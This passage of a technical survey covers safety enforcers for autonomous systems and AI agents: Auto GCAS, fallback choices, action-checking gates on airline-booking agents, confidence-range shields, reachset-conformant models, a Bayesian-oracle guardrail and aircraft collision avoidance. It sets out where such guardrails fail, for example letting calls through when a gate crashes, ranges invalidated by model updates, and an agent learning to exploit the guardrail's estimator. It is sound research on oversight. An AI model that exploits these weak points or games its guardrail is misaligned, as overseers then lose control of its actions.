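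The guarantee is also limited to what *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. A driver who breaks the rules may do something that the prediction leaves out. The emergency manoeuvre relies on the same prediction as the check, so neither accounts for behaviour that the prediction omits. The predictions of Uber's vehicle in Tempe left out jaywalkers, and checking an emergency manoeuvre against those predictions would not have added them.

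### Ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. It continually computes the path the aircraft would take during the system's own recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, and compares that path with a terrain map. It does not try to predict what the pilot will do. When the path plus a safety buffer touches the terrain, the system takes over, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

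The designers deliberately made the system intervene late. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study of how late the system should intervene, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery is possible. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a pull-up within this limit is not a nuisance because an alert pilot would already have reacted.

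At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds. Errors in the map, the measured position or the predicted manoeuvre have to fit within that margin and the safety buffer. This is feasible partly because terrain does not move and engineers know the aircraft's performance well. Auto GCAS stays inactive when a subsystem it needs has failed, since a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

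Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the failure rate per pull-up is below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts probably differ because the sources date from different years. They are strong evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but they omit false pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

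### Fallbacks for AI agents

An AI agent has no single recovery manoeuvre, so developers have to choose what happens when they no longer trust the predictions. For the database agent, the result depends on when the switch happens:

| Fallback | No connection open | Open, agent can close | Open, agent cannot close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | Policy holds, task unfinished | Connection stays open | Connection stays open |
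| Refuse every call except "close" | Policy holds, task unfinished | Policy holds if the agent closes | Connection stays open |
| Ask a person | Policy holds, task waits | Connection stays open until the person acts | Policy holds if the person can close it |

Halting is a good fallback when nothing is unfinished, such as when a car is already parked. Otherwise, it can greatly reduce the amount of work an agent completes, as it did in ProbGuard's household tests. It can also leave an obligation unmet, such as closing an open connection, so an enforcer should close the connection before halting the agent if it can.

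A person can sometimes do what neither the agent nor the enforcer can, but needs time and attention. In May 2016, an instructor radioed a student pilot three times to recover from a dive, but the student was unconscious and Auto GCAS had to pull the aircraft up. People overseeing AI agents often have more time, because a database call can usually wait. Their attention is less certain, as the tests with dangerous commands in Claude Code showed. Model errors would probably trigger far fewer requests than routine permission prompts, so people might read those requests more carefully.

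Rule checks at the moment of each action have better experimental support. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested them on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes their bookings. The booking tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. Without checks, 78% of the failures with GPT-4o-mini were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

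Reddy and colleagues added four checks, which they call gates. These block ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent hasn't read. Each gate compares the proposed call with the current database and makes no predictions. If it rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
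|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates raised task success because a forbidden write usually ruins the task as well as breaking the policy. In the first test, 25 of the 31 additional successes were in tasks where a gate had blocked something. The GPT-4o-mini agent also became more consistent, and its chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%. The result for the stronger GPT-5.2 is less certain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points and the researchers did not repeat the test.

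In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking record, so it works even if the agent believes the customer.

These tasks suit reactive enforcement particularly well because the gates mostly forbid individual writes, and a blocked cancellation leaves nothing half-finished. The study also compares gates against no enforcement rather than against a predictive enforcer, so it doesn't measure how much an agent would lose by falling back from predictions to rules.

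The quality of the gates varied widely. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with a correct solution of the task. The cancellation gate was right about all 161 calls it blocked, but the baggage gate was right about only two of 42. They attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. But removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only two points, while removing any other gate raised success by three to six points. Differences this small may be due to chance, but they suggest that some gates did more harm than good.

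Even when a gate correctly blocked a call, the agent did not always complete the task. In one task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same gate and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks in which gates intervened. In a separate test on retail tasks, where the tools already enforce the rules, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a faulty gate blocked corrected calls. Reddy and colleagues also used the same set of airline tasks to write and test the gates. They note that rules requiring human judgement need other mechanisms.

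If a gate crashes, their system lets the call through. This avoids spurious blocks in a benchmark but would be a poor choice for a fallback, because the enforcer would again release actions it could not check.

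## Evidence for deliberately cautious models

A cautious model is designed to err towards blocking under the rule in use. For an enforcer that compares a risk with a limit, that means overestimating the risk.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

The main construction replaces each estimated probability with a range that contains the true value at a stated confidence level. The enforcer then treats the worst value in the range as the true one.

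Suppose an enforcer may release an action only if its risk of failure is at most 10%, and the action failed five times in 100 independent trials. An enforcer that relies on the estimate of 5% releases it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a range that extends

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

on either side of the estimate, where n is the number of trials and 1 − δ is the confidence. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 13.6 percentage points. The range reaches 18.6%, so a cautious enforcer blocks the action. If the action failed 500 times in 10,000 trials, the estimate is still 5%, but the range reaches only 6.4% and the enforcer releases the action.

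Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with known limits, which makes it wider than necessary for a simple count of failures. The Clopper-Pearson range, which comes directly from the probabilities of such counts, is narrower:

| Trials | Failures | Upper end, Hoeffding | Upper end, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 160 | 8 | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| 800 | 40 | 9.8% | 6.7% |
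| 10,000 | 500 | 6.4% | 5.4% |

The enforcer can release the action after 160 trials with the narrower range, but only after about 740 with Hoeffding's. Some of the caution in such a model therefore comes from the choice of formula, and a better formula removes that part without weakening the guarantee.

In an earlier example, a developer saw one violation in 1,000 steps and estimated the hazard at 0.1% per step, when it was really 0.3%. The upper end of the Clopper-Pearson range for that record is 0.56%. Using that figure lowers the predicted chance of completing a 200-step task safely from 82% to 33%, so an enforcer with a 70% threshold correctly intervenes, which it would not do at 82%. But the real chance is 55%, so the cautious prediction is about as far off as the optimistic one.

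A model usually contains many probabilities, and all their ranges have to hold at once. The developer can divide the permitted error among the ranges. With 1,000 ranges and an overall confidence of 95%, each range needs a confidence of 99.995%. At 10,000 trials per range, the higher confidence raises the upper end of the Hoeffding range only modestly, from 6.4% to 7.3%.

### Shields built from ranges

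Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields from ranges of this kind. Their environments are Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains in which an agent chooses an action at every step. The construction works as follows:

1. In a simulator, try every action in every state a fixed number of times and count where it leads.
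2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson range for the probability of each transition.
3. For each state, compute the lowest risk of a violation that the agent can secure if an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the ranges.
4. Start each run with a budget equal to the highest violation probability that the designer accepts. Before each action, assign every possible next state a budget at least as large as its risk from step 3. Allow the action only if the average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities, stays within the current budget.

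Suppose the current budget is 5%, and an action leads either to a state with a risk of 2% or to one with a risk of 50%. In 100 trials, it led to the riskier state five times. The estimated average risk is therefore 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%, so a shield built from estimates allows the action. The robust shield instead uses the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the probability of reaching the riskier state, which is 11.3%. This gives an average risk of 7.4%, so it blocks the action. With 500 such outcomes in 10,000 trials, the upper limit is lower and the average risk falls to 4.6%, so the robust shield allows the action too.

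Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if every true probability lies within its range, any behaviour the shield allows keeps the total probability of a violation within the initial budget. This guarantee holds during and after training, with the same confidence as the ranges. They also prove, under some conditions on the abstraction, that the shield is close to the least restrictive possible for the given ranges. As the ranges shrink, the best reward available under the shield approaches the best any safe agent could earn in the true environment.

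They tested the method in simulation, in two variants of each of three environments:

| Environment | Task | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Keep a data buffer from running empty | At least 50% chance of using the fast mode no more than 50 times in 100 steps |
| Media streaming, alternative | The same | At least 50% chance that a danger level, which the fast mode tends to raise, never exceeds 20 |
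| Colour bomb grid | Reach coloured goals on a slippery 15 × 15 grid | At least 50% chance of never entering a bomb cell |
| Colour bomb grid, second variant | The same | At least 99% chance of reaching a medic within ten steps of any bomb and staying for another step |
| Pacman | Collect coins | At least 95% chance of never meeting the ghost |
| Slippery Pacman | The same, but 10% of moves go astray | At least 50% chance of never meeting the ghost |

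The comparison covered shields that use the true probabilities, shields that use point estimates, and two kinds of robust shield, only one of which is given the possible transitions in advance. The number of samples per state-action pair ranged from 10 to 20,000.

The robust shields met the safety requirement in every setting where Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could build one. Shields built from point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. With few samples, the robust shields stayed well above the required safety level but earned less reward. As the data increased, their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. In some cases, such as slippery Pacman, small samples gave probability ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

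The experiments are better evidence that point estimates fail than that the robust shields succeed. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and an agent that meets its requirement in 95% of episodes has a 46% chance of passing all 15, so the 99% requirement is hard to test. The main evidence for the robust shields is the proof, which assumes that the samples come from the same environment in which the agent later acts. This is easy to arrange when the same simulator is used for both sampling and acting.

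A range also cannot show that a transition is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows every possible transition or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Under the second assumption, if an action leads to the same state every time, ruling out other outcomes takes about 370 trials for a minimum of 1% and about 3,700 for a minimum of 0.1%, at 95% confidence for that action alone. A database agent that quits early after one write in 5,000 would violate either assumption.

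Counting also requires a list of states. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) studies simulated robots that navigate from images, where no such list exists. The shield samples possible futures from a learned world model and adds a margin for estimation error. If the designer wants 90% of futures to be safe and the estimate may be off by three percentage points, at least 93% of the sampled futures must be safe. If fewer are, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action. In simulation, this led to far fewer violations than other safety-aware learning methods. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker than a classical shield's because it relies on learned components and sampling.

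### Models that contain all recorded behaviour

Models of cars and robots predict continuous quantities, and engineers can make such a model cautious by having it predict a set of possible values at each time step instead of a single value. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step of every test case, its predicted set contains every output that the real system can produce. If such a model's set never touches an unsafe region, the real system never enters that region either. Reachset-conformant models are the continuous counterpart of overapproximating models. However, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that developers can only check conformance on the samples they have and cannot prove it in general.

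A wide enough tube would contain any measurement, so the method looks for the narrowest tube that contains them all. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) does this for robots by minimising the size of the reachable sets over all test cases. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues applied the idea to a car brake on a test bench. They started with ordinary equations for pressure and friction, added an uncertain term wherever the equations might be wrong, and used linear programming to find the smallest bounds on these terms that kept every measurement inside the tube.

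The researchers ran eight tests, which differed in temperature and in whether the brake had been wet or corroded. A single ordinary model fitted to six of the tests had squared pressure errors roughly 8 to 17 times as large as models fitted to one test each. The widened model, built from the same six tests, contained every measurement from all eight, including the two tests the researchers had held back.

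That is encouraging, but the formal guarantee is weak with so little data. If the method fits d bounds to n test runs, the expected probability that a new run stays inside the tube is at least

1 − d / (n + 1).

With six bounds and six runs, the guarantee is only 14%. Reaching 95% would take 119 runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee needs considerably more tests. All eight tests also used the same brake command, and the guarantee covers only new runs that resemble the recorded ones.

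Simulation provides better evidence for the statistics. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) uses the example of a pendulum whose real length differs by 5% from the modelled one. According to its bounds, 500 recorded runs are enough for 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%, and about 1,160 runs are enough for 98% coverage. The researchers repeated the fitting 2,400 times with smaller samples, and coverage fell below the bound for 99% confidence in five cases, where the theory permits about 24. The bounds require independent runs recorded under the same conditions in which engineers later use the model.

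In one case in the brake study, the researchers doubled a gain in the pressure controller, which made pressure build up faster. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start of the recording, the measurements left the old tube. One new test was enough to repair the model, and the repair widened the bound on the pressure response from 1.30 to 1.71 and the one on braking torque from 0.27 to 0.73. If no measurements of the changed system exist yet, the model can't be repaired this way. Lützow and colleagues suggest widening the tube in that case by a margin based on engineering judgement, and they state that this comes without a statistical guarantee.

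### The most pessimistic plausible theory

An enforcer for a general AI agent may be unable to identify which model has the right structure, let alone the right probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that assigns prior probabilities to many candidate theories of the world and updates them as observations arrive. The guardrail blocks an action if the risk of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory is above a limit.

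A parameter α determines what counts as plausible. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 15% | 8% |
| D | 5% | 90% |

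With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A, B and C but drops D, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%. The highest remaining prediction is 8%, below the 10% limit, so the guardrail allows the action. With α = 0.01, it also keeps D and blocks the action. A guardrail that averages the theories puts the risk at 6.8% and allows the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays among the plausible theories. In that case, the guardrail's figure is never lower than the real risk. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates with a prior probability above zero, but it does not require independent observations. They also prove a simpler result for independent observations, which holds after enough data, though it does not establish how much is enough.

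Their experiment is a simulated game with ten levers and up to 25 turns. Each lever pays a random reward whose average depends on hidden features, and the game explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting:

- With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, and both explosions and rewards were low.
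- With α close to one, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent.
- In between, it performed much like the guardrail that averages the theories. Sometimes it was worse on both explosions and reward, and sometimes better.

The guarantee applies mostly where the guardrail is least useful. The 1,024 possible sets of hidden features are all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues found that, at large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true risk of 50%. It still overestimated risks more often than the theory promised, but mainly for less dangerous actions, where overestimates matter less.

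They list overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit all the data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Realistic agents would also involve too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to estimate their probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The work therefore offers a proof and a small simulation, but has not yet been tested with an AI agent that does useful work.

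### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large transport aircraft carry TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft may come too close. It advises pilots and blocks nothing, but its design involves the same trade-off between late warnings and false ones. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) distinguishes three ways to predict the other aircraft's path. TCAS follows the most likely path and relies on complicated rules to cover deviations. A worst-case system alerts if any possible manoeuvre would bring the aircraft too close together. A probabilistic system weights every possible path by its likelihood.

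They argue against the worst-case approach because it can cause too many alerts. Pilots who receive too many may stop complying, and an unnecessary climb to avoid one aircraft can bring the plane close to another. Too much caution can therefore cause a collision, as it did when the robot took a detour into a wall.

Their own system is probabilistic. It assigns penalties to collisions and alerts, then computes the best advice for each situation with dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from possible outcomes. In millions of simulated encounters, it had a lower probability of collision and a lower alert rate than TCAS. Its caution comes mostly from penalizing collisions far more than alerts, while the model itself is meant to be accurate.

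*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) examines the concern that inaccuracies in the model used to optimize the logic could become vulnerabilities once the system is in use. The later report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also includes tests in which the simulated aircraft behave differently from those in the model. These tests are more demanding than the usual ones, which use the same model to produce the logic and the encounters, but the researchers still choose which errors to try.

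*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, addresses one error in the earlier logic, which assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same way. Deviations from that assumed response can make flight less safe. In terms of a shield's game, the model had overstated what the controlled side can do. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced the fixed response with a probabilistic one. This is a targeted kind of caution, which corrects a known optimistic assumption without treating every imaginable manoeuvre as equally important.

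ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, also derives its advice from a probabilistic model. Formal verification has proved parts of its advice table safe and found other situations in which following the table could lead to a near collision. In the version for unmanned aircraft, strictly following the guidance to stay well clear can leave two aircraft unable to pass each other, as a robot can freeze in a crowd. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues argue that the simulations now used to validate such systems reflect sensor noise and differences between pilots only to a limited extent.

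### Objections to caution and possible replies

A range protects only against errors in the quantities it covers. Suppose 500 failures in 10,000 trials give a range whose upper end is 6.4%, and an update to the agent's language model then raises the failure rate to 12%. The enforcer still acts on 6.4%, and more data from before the update would have made the range narrower and the false assurance stronger. The range also doesn't protect against an abstraction that merges safe and dangerous situations, and ProbGuard's accuracy bounds have the same limit.

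One remedy is to add a conformance check that detects when behaviour leaves the range. This worked for the brake, where the new measurements clearly fell outside the tube. It works less well for probabilities, where errors take many trials to detect. Discarding old data after every major update is safer, but it widens the range again, so the enforcer blocks more.

The most common practical complaint about these ranges is that they are too wide, and in a simulation more data usually solves this. Halving a range's width takes about four times as many trials. The number of trials needed to permit an action depends on how close the true risk is to the limit. With a limit of 10% and a failure rate of 5%, the Clopper-Pearson range permits the action after 160 trials with eight failures. At a failure rate of 9%, it takes over 3,000 trials with nearly 300 failures. Developers can therefore save effort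 by collecting data mainly for useful actions whose ranges still cross the limit, since narrowing the other ranges wouldn't change any decision.

However, more data does not narrow every cautious model. A range around a probability shrinks as trials accumulate, but a tube that must contain all recorded runs can only stay the same or grow while the system is unchanged. More data strengthens the tube's guarantee, but narrowing the tube requires better equations or removing old runs that no longer represent the system.

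Designers can also lose less performance to caution without changing the model. A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe region or stuck before it reaches its goal. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) let the robot simulate several steps ahead with the shield active and choose the safe action with the best predicted outcome. In their grid simulations, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best path. The safety guarantee is unchanged and still depends on a conservative model of the system.

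The most serious objection is that the trials themselves can do harm, as with shields that learn from an agent's violations. Developers can collect data in a simulator, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did, or on a copy of the database, but the guarantee then covers only the simulator or the copy, and someone has to show that the real system behaves the same way. The model could also learn from a human mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which Bengio and colleagues suggest as a way to limit overcaution.

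A cautious enforcer can also start with the few actions it has good evidence for and permit others as data arrives. This is safer than free exploration, but blocked actions produce no new data. If the risk limit is 10%, an action that failed five times in 100 trials would stay blocked, even if its true risk is 5%, unless someone ran another 60 trials where failures could do no damage.
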